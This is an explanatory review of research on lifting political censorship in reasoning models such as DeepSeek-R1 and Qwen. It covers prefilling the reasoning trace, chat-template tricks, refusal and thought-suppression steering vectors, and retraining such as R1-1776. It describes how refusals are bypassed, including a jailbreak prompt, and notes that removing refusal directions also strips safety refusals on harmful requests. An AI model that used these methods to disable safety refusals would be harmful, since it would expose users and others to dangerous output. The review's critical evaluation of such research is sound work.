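The phrase may sometimes have needed several copies because of where it was placed. Naseh and colleagues describe it as an addition to the prompt and mention that models tend to repeat patterns in it. If the phrase was in the user's message, R1 still had to open its own trace and could still close it. On a private machine, a tester can put the phrase after the marker that opens the model's turn, so that the model starts partway through a sentence of reasoning. This requires software that lets the user write part of the model's turn,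 which a normal chat window doesn't allow.

The method works only if the model censors less when it reasons, which isn't true of every model. Casademunt and colleagues found that turning reasoning on did not significantly change the honesty of their two Qwen3 models. If the two conditional probabilities are about the same, changing *c* achieves nothing. They tested few-shot examples and text completion instead on Qwen3.5 and the later R1-0528, and both methods brought out many more facts than ordinary questions did.

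A model can still refuse to answer after it has started to reason. When Naseh and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, its trace covered the mourning for the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, martial law and the killings of 3–4 June. The trace then included a statement that the model couldn't discuss China's internal affairs, and the answer referred the user to "authoritative, region-appropriate sources". In such a case, the user can get the information from the trace.

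### Thought token forcing

In January 2025, Rager and Bau had used a similar technique, which they call thought token forcing. They asked R1 what happened at the Tiananmen Square protests. Normally it replied that it wasn't sure how to approach this type of question and suggested mathematics or coding instead. When they started its reasoning with "I know this.", R1 described students and workers demanding free speech, democratic government and an end to corruption, followed by martial law and the use of the army.

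The supplied opening "I know this" is a claim to have the answer, unlike "Okay, the user is asking". A model that continues from such a claim will probably make up details if it has never heard of the event. The risk is greater when the opening describes the expected finding, like the one Rager and Bau used to get R1's list of forbidden topics.

The same problem affects workarounds that dictate a style. Daily Dot describes a prompt by a user known as Pliny the Liberator that made DeepSeek call Taiwan a country. The answer began with a promise to "vaporize the propaganda" and included a comparison of itself to a Molotov cocktail. The prompt's instructions probably shaped much of the answer, so it is poor evidence of what the model would say about Taiwan without either censorship or a dictated style.

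Rager and colleagues write that prefilling can carry the evaluator's bias into the output, and that testers should independently verify what they find. Their crawler does this by asking about each listed topic again without prefilling. This check can confirm that the model refuses a topic, but it can't verify factual claims the model made when prefilled, because without prefilling the model goes back to refusing.

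When looking for facts, a tester can instead vary the opening, starting one set of runs with the neutral phrase, another with "I know this" and a third with "I'm not sure I know much about this". A date or name that appears in all three sets is less likely to come from the wording. Trying "I know this" on a few invented protests shows how often the model makes up details after that opening.

Developers can train models to resist these techniques. Rager and Bau acknowledge that publishing an auditing method lets developers do this, but they considered prefilling already well known. Rager and colleagues mention a defence by Zhang and colleagues that teaches a model to write a special reset token and discard what came before it. If a prefill fails on a newer model, the model may have the knowledge but have been trained to resist prefilling.

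### DeepSeek's template advice

DeepSeek recommends a weaker form of the same intervention, which is to make every output begin with the opening think tag and a line break. In *Update README.md*, msr2000 added a warning to the R1 usage notes that the models "tend to bypass thinking pattern" on certain queries, which can harm their performance.

The line break probably makes this work, since R1's censored replies already begin with the opening tag. The empty trace in DeepSeek's notes has two line breaks between its tags, and many models store two consecutive line breaks as a single token. If R1 does too, forcing a single line break interrupts the sequence it learned for an empty trace, and the text now resembles the start of a normal trace. This explanation is an inference, because Naseh and colleagues measured the effect of the longer phrase, not of the line break alone.

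DeepSeek later added the tag to its chat templates, so copies of a model can behave differently even without retraining. In *Update tokenizer_config.json*, erichartford complained to Neural Magic, which publishes quantised models, that its copy of a DeepSeek model "often skips thinking" because the template lacked the tag. Neural Magic replied that it had copied the model on release day, before DeepSeek changed the template, and would update all of its quantised versions.

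Testers can therefore mistake the effect of a new template for the effect of retraining. In an invented example, an early copy of R1 censors 90% of a question set, and a retrained version with the newer template censors 20%. The retraining seems to have removed 70 percentage points, but if the original weights censor only 25% with the newer template, it accounts for only five of them. Testers can separate the two effects by running both sets of weights with both templates. It also helps to compare the exact text that each copy received, since a product advertised as uncensored may differ from the original only in its template or system prompt.

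Templates can create false signs of censorship too. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows that Qwen3's template inserts an empty, already closed reasoning section whenever the user switches thinking off, so every reply has an empty trace, whatever the subject. With thinking on, Qwen3 can either reason or skip reasoning. QwQ's template always opens the trace, which may partly explain why the downloaded QwQ refused so few of R1's prompts.

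The software that separates the trace from the answer can also produce false signs of thought suppression. When DeepSeek put the trace's opening tag in R1's template, the tag became part of the input and disappeared from the output. According to a Hugging Face discussion opened by kebeliu, vLLM, a common program for running models, then failed to recognise the reasoning and returned an empty field for it. A script that reads only this field would record thought suppression in replies with pages of reasoning, an error that can be caught by checking the raw output.

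### When a workaround has succeeded

The 97.86% is the share of replies in which R1 reasoned and then gave something other than a refusal or a stock statement. It doesn't measure how many of those 9,815 answers were true. Naseh and colleagues had two language models compare the accuracy of answers from R1 and Perplexity's retrained R1-1776 on a sample of 600 prompts, but the judges only chose the better answer in each pair, which could still be wrong.

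A full trace doesn't guarantee a full answer either. For the 99 topics with the most deleted articles, Qiu and colleagues compared the number of topic words in R1's trace with the number in its answer. They report that sensitive keywords consistently appear in the reasoning but not in the answer. A tester who checks only that the model reasoned and didn't refuse would count those replies as successes.

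Even R1's answer in the well-known Tiananmen example needs checking. After "I know this", R1 wrote that estimates put the casualties in the thousands. DW puts the dead at hundreds, if not thousands. R1's figure may include the wounded, which would make the two compatible, but a reader could easily take it as a death toll. The answer is far more informative than a refusal, though its figure needs a source before anyone quotes it.

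It is therefore better to score a workaround by how many checked facts the answers state and how many they contradict than by how many refusals it removes. If both numbers rise, the answers contain more claims but are not clearly more reliable. Someone also has to read a sample of the answers, because automatic counting can misjudge the context. With the text-completion method, for instance, Casademunt and colleagues found false statements that the model presented as what a censored AI would say.

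## Steering the model away from suppression

Steering shifts the model's activations while it generates text, without changing the stored weights. Prefilling, by contrast, changes only the model's input. Steering requires access to the activations, so a tester can do it on a private machine but not through an ordinary API.

The first step is to find the direction along which the model's activations vary most between opposite instructions. Willison describes doing this by running many pairs, such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad", and comparing the activations they produce. Venhoff et al. (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used steering to control how often two of DeepSeek's distilled models backtracked or expressed uncertainty in their reasoning.

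### An example with two numbers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the direction for skipping the reasoning is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. Neutral prompts sit at (0, 0), and a question about Tiananmen Square produces the activation *h* = (5, 5). Its projection, meaning how far it extends along *v*, is

h · v = 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7

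Subtracting 7 times *v* removes the projection:

h − 7v = (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new activation has a projection of zero, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Whatever lay at right angles to *v* is unchanged. To push the model towards reasoning, the software subtracts some more, for example 4*v*:

(0.8, −0.6) − 4v = (−1.6, −3.8)

The projection is now −4. Removing the original projection first brings every question to this same point along *v*. A simpler method only subtracts 4*v* from the original activation. The Tiananmen question would then end up at 3, still on the side of skipping, and a question that started at 1 would end up at −3.

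### A direction for skipped reasoning

Cyberey and Evans looked for such a direction in three of DeepSeek's distilled models, all based on Qwen. They first measured how often the models skipped their reasoning on 1,455 sensitive prompts, most from the public CCP-Sensitive collection and the rest from Lin's DECCP. For comparison, they used 500 harmless and 513 harmful prompts. The table gives percentages of replies.

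| Model | Sensitive: refused | Sensitive: skipped reasoning | Sensitive: skipped, no refusal | Harmless: skipped reasoning | Harmful: skipped reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 25 | 60 | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 billion | 32 | 75 | 44 | 2 | 5 |
| 32 billion | 44 | 75 | 33 | 2 | 3 |

Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in the distilled models, so these rates must depend heavily on the prompts and setup. In this test, though, skipped reasoning was largely specific to Chinese politics. The form of censorship also varied by subject. Questions about the Cultural Revolution or Xi Jinping's wealth often drew a refusal, while questions about the sovereignty of Taiwan or Tibet usually drew an official statement.

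The prompts already included the opening think tag, which evidently wasn't enough to make the models reason. Whether they did depended on the next token. They reasoned if it was a single line break and closed the trace immediately if it was a double one. These models encode a double line break as one token, which supports the earlier explanation for DeepSeek's advice to force a single line break.

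Cyberey and Evans built their direction from these two tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model:

1. They gave each prompt a thought suppression score, *s* = P(double line break) − P(single line break). It is 1 if the model is certain to skip its reasoning and −1 if it is certain to reason.
2. They sorted the prompts into those with a clearly positive score, those with a clearly negative score and a neutral group in between. At each layer they recorded every prompt's activation *h* at its last token, and used the neutral group's average, *o*, as the reference point.
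3. They calculated a weighted average for the positive group, in which a prompt that scored 0.9 counts three times as much as one that scored 0.3:

   m = Σ s(x) (h_x − o) / Σ s(x)

   They did the same for the negative group, scaled both averages to length 1 and subtracted the second from the first.
4. They tested the resulting direction from each layer on separate prompts and chose the layer where the projections best matched the scores. They left out the layers closest to the output, because changes there can garble the text. (The printed formula excludes the early layers instead, but the layers the paper lists for other models show that this is a misprint.)
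5. To steer, they removed each activation's projection and added a multiple of the direction:

   h′ = h − [(h − o) · v] v + λkv

Here *v* has length 1, and *k* is roughly the projection of a prompt on which the model is certain to skip its reasoning. The coefficient *λ* sets the strength, and negative values make reasoning more likely. In the two-number example, if *k* is 8, the shift of −4 corresponds to *λ* = −0.5. The software repeats the operation at every token of the prompt and the reply.

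Cyberey and Evans used about 1,800 prompts to calculate candidate directions, 1,000 to choose the layer, and 2,200 to test the result. The sensitive test prompts came from a different collection than those used to build the direction, so the direction didn't just fit the wording of one list.

They say a prompt's projection correlates highly with its thought suppression score, but they give no coefficient. They say the correlation was higher than for a similar direction based on refusals, which had coefficients of 0.71 to 0.95 in eight chat models. Part of the correlation may come from the mix of prompts. Sensitive prompts had the highest projections and the highest scores, and a direction that only separated Chinese politics from everything else would produce the same pattern. Calculating the correlation within the sensitive prompts alone would show whether the direction also predicts which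 of them make the model skip its reasoning.

If it does, a tester could use the projection to screen questions, because it is available before the model generates any text. That would be much faster than generating thousands of replies.

Steering changed the choice of the next token as intended. Negative coefficients made the single line break more likely, and positive ones made it less likely. At *λ* = 0, where the software only removes the projection, the two kinds of line break became about equally likely. Removing the direction therefore leaves the model about as likely to skip reasoning as to reason, which falls short of restoring normal reasoning.

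However, this experiment measured one token, not the quality of the answers. The paper gives only a handful of example answers. Each example uses a different set of coefficients, some well outside the −1 to 1 range for which Cyberey and Evans designed the scale. They don't report what share of the censored questions got an informative answer at any one setting.

### What the steered answers contain

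Without steering, the 7-billion-parameter model refused to say what happened in China on 4 June 1989. At *λ* = −1.6, it described demonstrations by students and workers, the government's use of force and deaths. But it wrote that the protests began on 4 June, by which time the army had crushed them. The trace mentioned tear gas and rubber bullets, "and maybe even some horses or tanks", but the answer stated as fact that the government had used all of these. It didn't mention that soldiers fired live ammunition at people. The answer is better than a refusal, but it would mislead readers about the date of the massacre and the weapons used.

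At *λ* = −1, the model also explained why the massacre is taboo in China. It listed political suppression, media control and internet censorship, and suggested that people in "collectivist societies" might find such discussions inappropriate and that the government may see the event as a phase of national healing. The answer seems to retain part of the official outlook, though no refusal test would flag it.

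The Taiwan example is harder to interpret. The prompt asked for persuasive talking points for Taiwan's separation from China.

| Coefficient | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, and the government opposes separatism |
| −0.5 | calls the belief that Taiwan is independent a "misconception" | claims to argue for independence, but stresses that Taiwan is historically Chinese and proposes making it a special province |
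| −1.5 | calls Taiwan "an independent region" but also says it has always been Chinese | states that other countries have long recognised Taiwan as an independent nation |

The last answer is weak evidence for Cyberey and Evans's claim that the model finally "recognizes Taiwan as an independent nation". The user had asked for arguments in favour of independence, so a model that was only following instructions would write that Taiwan is independent, whatever it would say in reply to a neutral question. The longer transcript that Cyberey and Evans published online weakens the claim further, because later in the same answer the model recommends respecting the consensus on the One China policy and writes that independence would maintain "China's sovereignty and territorial integrity".

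The traces are more revealing because they should contain the model's assumptions as well as its advocacy. At −0.5, the model treated Taiwan's independence as an error to correct. At −1.5, it wrote that Taiwan "gained international recognition as an independent nation" in 1971. In fact, Taiwan's government lost China's seat at the United Nations to the government in Beijing that year. If steering had only lifted a restriction on reasoning, it is not obvious why stronger steering would produce a new false claim in favour of the other side.

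This could happen because of how Cyberey and Evans built the direction. The prompts on its positive side are probably mostly questions about Chinese politics, many of which the model answers with an official statement. Their average activation may therefore represent the subject of China and the official position as well as skipping the reasoning. Steering the model far enough in the opposite direction could then reverse the position as well as restore the reasoning. But the paper shows one reply at each strength, and two replies from the same model can differ by chance, so steering may have added a slant, but the example doesn't prove it.

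A tester can check this in three ways:

- Ask neutral questions, such as what Taiwan's political status is, at least ten times at each strength, and score the answers against a list of facts. If a stronger push removes official claims but adds false ones from the other side, steering has added a slant.
- Switch the steering off once the model has written the first token of its reasoning. The choice between the two line breaks happens only once, yet the software keeps altering the activations until the end of the answer. If the political verdict changes only with continuous steering, restored reasoning can't be the cause.
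- Force a single line break after the opening tag without steering. This produces the same token with certainty and leaves the activations alone. If the answers are as good, the tester has no need to steer.

Cyberey and Evans report none of these comparisons.

Restoring the reasoning also doesn't guarantee an answer. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that, in some replies, R1's trace contained facts that its answer left out. When Cyberey and Evans asked for code words based on Winnie the Pooh, a nickname that Chinese censors associate with Xi Jinping, the model refused without reasoning. Steered at −1.5, it reasoned, mentioned its guidelines and refused again. Steered at −2.5, it wrote several paragraphs of weak baking jokes, wrongly treating Winnie the Pooh as a baker, and gave no usable code words.

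### Refusal Steering

In December 2025, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus of the company Multiverse Computing published a larger test, *Refusal Steering*, which mainly studied Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 80 billion parameters. They first tried to detect refusals by searching for set phrases, as Cyberey and Evans did for chat models, but this failed because the newer models often gave an official narrative or changed the subject.

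They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B judge the answers instead. Its instructions list twelve forms of refusal, including feigned ignorance, extreme vagueness, propaganda and a long account of Tiananmen Square in 1989 that never mentions the protests. Incoherent text also counts as a refusal, so a model broken by steering isn't mistaken for an uncensored one. "Refusal" therefore covers much more in their results than in most of the studies described so far, including template answers.

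For each prompt, they generated five answers. The judge gave answer *i* a label *z_i* of +1 for a refusal and −1 otherwise, and the refusal confidence score is the weighted average

c = Σ w_i z_i

where answers that the model was more likely to write get a larger weight *w_i*. The paper says that the five answers came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. That would make them identical, with equal weights, so the score could only be ±0.2, ±0.6 or ±1. No prompt could then fall between −0.15 and 0.15, the range the researchers define as neutral. Since they do report neutral prompts, they probably sampled the answers, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.

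The simplest direction is the difference Δ between the average activation on refused prompts and the average on answered prompts. The researchers' main addition was to correct it for how much the activations on answered prompts vary anyway:

v ∝ (C + 0.01 I)^(−1) Δ

*C* is the covariance matrix of those activations, which records how they spread out, and *I* is the identity matrix. Adding 0.01 *I*, called ridge regularisation, prevents division by numbers close to zero.

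For two numbers that vary independently, the correction divides the difference in each number by that number's variance plus 0.01. Suppose the difference is (1, 1), and that on ordinary answered prompts the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. Dividing gives about (0.25, 3.85), or (0.06, 1.00) after scaling to length 1. Without the correction, the direction would be (0.71, 0.71). The corrected direction gives the first number little weight because that number varies so much on ordinary prompts that a difference of 1 is weak evidence of refusal.

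They tried the uncorrected and corrected versions, each with and without weighting by the confidence score, for four methods in total. They also used two sets of training prompts. The smaller set contained 579 sensitive and 562 general prompts about China. The extended set added further sensitive prompts, as well as mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation.

Software then searched for the layers and strength to use. Among the settings that reduced refusals enough on held-out prompts, it picked the one that least changed the probability of 128 ordinary answers. In every case it chose a fixed shift without first removing the projection, a step Cyberey and Evans had included.

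### Political refusals, safety refusals and ability

The table shows results for the most relevant configurations as rounded percentages. The political test uses 340 prompts from CCP-Sensitive. The safety test, JailbreakBench, has 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse.

| Model and direction | Political refusals | Safety refusals | School mathematics | Programming | Engineering questions |
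|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80B, no steering | 92 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 77 |
| 80B, simple difference, China prompts | 33 | 81 | 96 | 95 | 73 |
| 80B, weighted, extended prompts | 34 | 84 | 94 | 95 | 71 |
| 80B, weighted and corrected, extended prompts | 24 | 99 | 96 | 94 | 68 |
| 4B reasoning model, no steering | 81 | 98 | 95 | 87 | 67 |
| 4B reasoning model, weighted and corrected | 35 | 78 | 95 | 87 | 66 |
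| 4B chat model, no steering | 89 | 99 | 93 | 74 | 62 |
| 4B chat model, weighted and corrected | 33 | 55 | 94 | 73 | 61 |

With the best configuration, political refusals on the 80-billion-parameter model fell from 314 prompts to 81, while safety refusals stayed at 99 out of 100. García-Ferrero and colleagues conclude that steering can remove political refusals and keep the safety training. This configuration did so, but in the other seven they tried on the same model, safety refusals fell to between 81% and 92%. The automatic search measured only political refusals and ordinary answers, so it did nothing to protect safety refusals. On the two smaller models, the same method reduced safety refusals by 20 and 44 points.

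The researchers suggest that a larger model keeps different kinds of refusal further apart in its activations, which is plausible. However, they tested only one large model, and most of its configurations lost safety refusals too. The best result may not carry over to another model, or even to a slightly different set of training prompts.

The test also doesn't show how well the directions work on new subjects. The researchers kept the 340 test prompts out of training, but hundreds of the training prompts came from the same collection. Its makers wrote a few prompts on each subject by hand and used software to produce similar ones, so most test prompts probably had close variants in the training set. A harder test would keep whole subjects, such as Tibet, out of training.

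García-Ferrero and colleagues consider a refusal rate of 30–40% reasonable on this collection, because some of its prompts ask for help with incitement to insurrection or other serious crimes. With the best configuration, the model refused 24%, which is below that range. They describe this as complete removal of political refusals, but the model may equally have answered a few requests it had good reason to decline. Reading the prompts it stopped refusing would settle this.

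The steered model mostly kept its general ability. It solved three fewer of 164 programming problems, which could be chance. But on a difficult multiple-choice test, its score fell by nine points on engineering questions and from 73% to 70% on philosophy questions. The researchers ran only three subjects from that test, so the effect on the others is unknown. Someone who wants to use a steered model for ordinary work should test it on that work first.

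The researchers also steered the model in the opposite direction, to make it refuse political questions. On questions about other countries, such as whether the European Union would be better off without Ursula von der Leyen, the refusal rate rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect on them. When they tried to reach 100%, the model also refused most general prompts. The direction is evidently not specific to China, even though the censored prompts used to find it were all meant to be about China. Subtracting it may therefore change answers about European politics too.

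Their evidence doesn't show that refusal is spread over many dimensions instead of lying along a single direction. They infer this because the direction's ten largest coordinates make up only 1.9% of its total magnitude, but a single direction can have any number of nonzero coordinates. In the two-number example, both coordinates of *v* = (0.6, 0.8) are nonzero, and *v* is still a single direction.

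García-Ferrero and colleagues didn't measure whether the steered answers were true. They print one about Tiananmen Square, which the unsteered model had declined to discuss. It gives a detailed timeline from the death of Hu Yaobang to the purge of Zhao Ziyang, and most of the main events are right. But it says Li Peng was vice premier on 18 April and became premier a month later, although he was premier throughout. It also names Chen Ziming as a victim under "Casualties", although he went to prison and lived until 2014. Another steered answer, on what young Chinese people think of their political system, cites exact percentages from surveys by Pew, YouGov and Peking University, and the researchers don't report checking any of them. The judge would pass such an answer because it checks for evasion and has no list of facts to compare the answer with.

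### Why a general refusal direction is a blunt tool

Many published refusal directions come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. They are convenient for political testing because the prompts are easy to find and no one has to decide what counts as sensitive, but steering away from one to get an answer about Tibet would also remove most of the model's safety refusals. Cyberey and Evans tested the effect of this kind of steering on safety refusals in eight chat models, including three versions of Qwen, using a separate direction for each. On JailbreakBench, the average probability of a refusal fell from 66–97%, depending on the model, to 2–16%.

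The direction seems to control refusal itself rather than any judgement about the subject. When Cyberey and Evans pushed Llama-2-7B towards refusal, it declined to write a haiku, saying it couldn't glorify violence. The calculation used no political questions, so the direction affects them only if the model refuses them the same way it refuses dangerous requests. Frank found that the political and safety directions were nearly at right angles in most of the models he compared.

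Removing a refusal direction can still help where a model does refuse. In tests by Casademunt and colleagues, doing this to Qwen3-32B brought out about as many facts as the best prompting methods. But there is much less refusal to remove when the model gives a template answer. In the distilled models, a third or more of the replies to sensitive prompts skipped the reasoning without refusing, including most of the replies on Taiwan's sovereignty. Frank's two small Qwen3.5 models refused none of his sensitive questions and still gave heavily slanted answers. False statements are no easier to correct this way, since a model that confidently misdates an event isn't refusing.

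For political censorship, it makes more sense to compare questions the model censors with similar ones it answers, and to count answers that repeat official statements as censored. The tester still has to check safety refusals, because the results for the 4-billion-parameter models show that a direction built largely from political prompts can weaken those refusals too. Frank's control with random directions, scaled to the same size as the steering, is also worth repeating.

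## Retraining the model to answer

Steering and prefilling require control of the software that runs the model. Retraining changes the model's weights, so everyone who uses the retrained copy gets the new behaviour, even through an ordinary chat window. It can also teach the model facts it never learned.

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects questions with the replies it wants and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

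L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here *x* is the question and *y_t* is the token at position *t* of the desired reply. The loss is high when the model assigns the reply a low probability. For example, if the desired reply starts its reasoning with "Okay" and the model gives this token a probability of 5%, the token adds about 3.0 to the loss. After training raises the probability to 95%, it adds only 0.05. Fine-tuning thus makes the model likely to write the token unprompted, whereas prefilling requires the user to supply it by hand each time.

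The training loss covers every token of the example answers, so the model also learns their tone and any mistakes in them. Because the same weights handle all subjects, training on Chinese politics can affect unrelated abilities.

### How Perplexity made R1-1776

The best-known retrained model is R1-1776, which Perplexity released in February 2025 and named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, gives its purpose as removing "Chinese Communist Party censorship" from R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the procedure:

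1. Human experts identified about 300 topics that are censored in China.
2. Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to detect text about these topics.
3. It kept 40,000 prompts that the classifier labelled sensitive with high confidence, leaving out any that contained personal information. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes them as users' prompts.
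4. For each prompt, the team produced a factual answer with a reasoning trace in R1's usual style.
5. It fine-tuned R1 on these pairs.

The fourth step matters most for accuracy, but it is the least documented. The model card doesn't identify the people or models that wrote the answers, or the sources they used.

Perplexity tested R1-1776 on more than 1,000 prompts in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether each answer was evasive or overly sanitised. They rated all of its answers uncensored, while the original R1 censored about 85% of the sensitive prompts, DeepSeek-V3 about 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5% and GPT-4o none. V3's rate was far lower in *R1dacted*, so Perplexity's judges probably used a broader definition of censorship.

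eWeek gives an example of the change Perplexity wanted. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 repeated China's claim to the island and made no forecast. R1-1776 gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks. The second answer is more useful to an investor, but Perplexity's test didn't measure whether such answers were correct.

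A small outside test also found that some censorship remained. A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests for writing critical of the Chinese government, such as an essay about the Great Firewall. R1-1776 refused a high number of the requests in Chinese, according to *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, a TechCrunch report reposted by BusinessGhana. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less likely to comply in Chinese than in English, so the gap isn't unique to models with Chinese origins. Best of AI's summary of the same report (2025) attributes the gap to "generalization failure", in which models trained on censored Chinese text are less likely to write criticism in Chinese. Rager and colleagues found that refusals also returned in a compressed copy of R1-1776.

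### Fewer refusals, less accurate answers

Naseh and colleagues compared R1-1776 with the original R1, which they prompted with the opening phrase "Okay, the user is asking". They sent all 10,030 prompts to R1-1776 through Perplexity's API and got no refusals or template answers. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate of such replies has an upper limit below 0.04%. R1 with the opening phrase still censored 215 replies. Retraining therefore removed slightly more censorship than the opening phrase did, but the comparison covered only English.

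The accuracy comparison had the opposite result. The researchers took 600 of the prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o's questions, and had two language models choose the more accurate answer in each pair.

| Comparison | R1 with opening phrase | R1-1776 |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate, according to GPT-4.1 | 58.17% | 41.83% |
| More accurate, according to o3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Closer to o3-mini-high's answer, according to GPT-4.1 | 69.83% | 30.17% |

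R1 had 349 wins out of 600 for GPT-4.1 (95% interval about 54–62%) and 375 out of 600 for o3 (about 59–66%), so chance in the choice of prompts doesn't explain the preference.

The size of the difference is harder to estimate because the judges had to name a winner for every pair, even if both answers were equally accurate. If half of the pairs were ties that GPT-4.1 decided at random, R1 would have won about 66% of the others. The totals also don't show how often the judges agreed. They could have chosen the same winner in as few as 124 of the 600 pairs or as many as 574, and whenever they disagreed, at least one of them was wrong.

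Both judges are OpenAI models, so they may have the same gaps in knowledge or favor the same style. A judge may also have no better information about a little-known dissident than the models it is judging. A stronger test would show the judges each pair of answers in both orders, allow ties, and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

In one of the printed examples, R1-1776 made checkable errors about Qin Yongmin, a Chinese democracy activist. It called him a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08. GPT-4.1 rejected both claims and preferred R1's answer, which traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and identified him as the founder of the China Democracy Party and a signatory, rather than an author, of Charter 08.

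R1-1776 wrongly links Qin to Tiananmen and Charter 08, the two best-known episodes of Chinese dissent. If many of the 40,000 example answers were about these episodes, the model could have learned to mention them whenever a question concerns a dissident. This is a guess from one example, and checking it would require the training data. Someone with access to R1-1776 could ask about 50 less famous activists and count how often it wrongly places them in Tiananmen Square.

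Naseh and colleagues take the last row of the table as a sign that R1-1776 may still be biased, because they regard o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased on China. This is weak evidence, because an answer can also differ from o3-mini-high's if it contains an error, covers other events or is longer. In addition, o3-mini-high's developer has its own policies.

Retraining may not be worth its cost. Post-training a model of about 700 billion parameters is beyond most academic budgets, while writing the opening phrase of the model's reasoning costs nothing beyond running the model. For a tester with a private copy, the phrase is the better first choice. A company that offers the model to the public has more reason to retrain it, because its customers can't write the start of the model's reasoning themselves.

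### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft released its own version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. The company trained it on about 350,000 examples on blocked topics, almost nine times as many as Perplexity used. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues write in their announcement that the team collected keywords, turned each into several questions, and translated the questions into various languages. R1 and Microsoft's internal models then produced the reasoning and answers. Hassan and colleagues don't explain how the team got R1 to answer questions it normally censors, or who checked the facts.

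Microsoft also added 110,000 examples of refusing harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests, from the public data for Tulu 3, so the same training run that removed one set of restrictions strengthened another.

Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* model card compares the three versions of R1. The blocked-topic test has about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, and an internal Microsoft model rated how relevant the answers were. For harmful requests, Microsoft used 320 items from HarmBench, a public safety test, and scored the answers with a publicly available classifier.

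| Measure | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-topic prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of answers, from 0 to 4 | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |
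| Harmful content in answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |

Microsoft describes the blocked-topic prompts as previously blocked, but the original R1 answered 30.7% of them, possibly because it had refused some by chance the first time. The fair baseline for the retrained models is therefore that rate, not zero.

The two retrained models differ by only about seven prompts on this test, which could easily be chance. An average over 11 languages can also hide a problem in one of them. If the prompts were evenly divided, each language had about 300. R1-1776 failed on about 30 prompts in total, so if all of those were in Chinese, it failed on about 10% of the Chinese prompts. That would reduce the conflict with xlr8harder's result.

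Hassan and colleagues think that R1-1776 scored lower on relevance because it gave "templated responses" that were factual but sometimes didn't fit the question. If they are right, fine-tuning partly replaced R1's official template with another. But the judge may have favoured MAI-DS-R1's style, because it was an internal Microsoft model and internal Microsoft models also helped write MAI-DS-R1's training answers. The relevance score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a confident answer with the wrong date could score 4.

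The benchmark results only partly support Perplexity's claim that retraining had no effect on reasoning. Perplexity found differences of a few tenths of a percentage point on three tests. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the scores were 79.8% and 80.96%, a gap of about a third of one problem. Microsoft found no difference on AIME, but R1-1776 lost more than eight points on school mathematics in Chinese and almost none in English. It scored below R1 on 15 of the 21 benchmark results in Microsoft's table, mostly by small amounts. Anyone who needs a model to work in Chinese should test R1-1776 in Chinese before choosing it.

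MAI-DS-R1's ten-point gain in programming is surprising because the published description of its training data doesn't mention programming. Nearly all of the gain came from the code completion part of the test, where the score rose from 26% to 54%. The code generation score fell slightly, from 70% to 69.2%. The model may have learned to finish within the 8,000-token limit or to use the expected format, rather than to write better code.

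R1-1776 gave harmful content in response to 154 requests, and R1 did so for 141. A gap this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so these figures don't show that removing political censorship weakened the model's other refusals. MAI-DS-R1 gave harmful content 67 times, but more than half of its improvement over R1 came from the 80 copyright requests, where the count fell from 60 to 21. On the remaining requests, the rates of harmful content were about 34% for R1, 38% for R1-1776 and 19% for MAI-DS-R1.

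In one of Microsoft's examples, R1 and R1-1776 both tried to write out the lyrics of a Billy Joel song, while MAI-DS-R1 declined because of copyright. Customers may or may not want this restriction, which the original model didn't apply.

MAI-DS-R1 is now harder to try because, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page, no provider has served it there since 12 December 2025. The weights are still public. Microsoft warns that its Azure service runs prompts and replies through a content filter by default.

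### Removing weights, then retraining

Multiverse Computing, whose researchers wrote *Refusal Steering*, sells models that it modifies by a different method. In *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), it announced a version of R1 with over 300 billion fewer parameters. The company claims to have found and removed the weights that store political restrictions, then restored accuracy through further training, which it calls healing. It makes the same claim for two newer models in *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026).

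These results come from the company's internal 2026 censorship benchmark, which combines Chinese political prompts with other sensitive prompts and jailbreak samples. The company says the edited models answer about as often as Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1. A combined rate could improve because the models answer more political questions or because they refuse fewer other requests. The company says in its announcement that safety protections remain intact but gives no separate figures for them.

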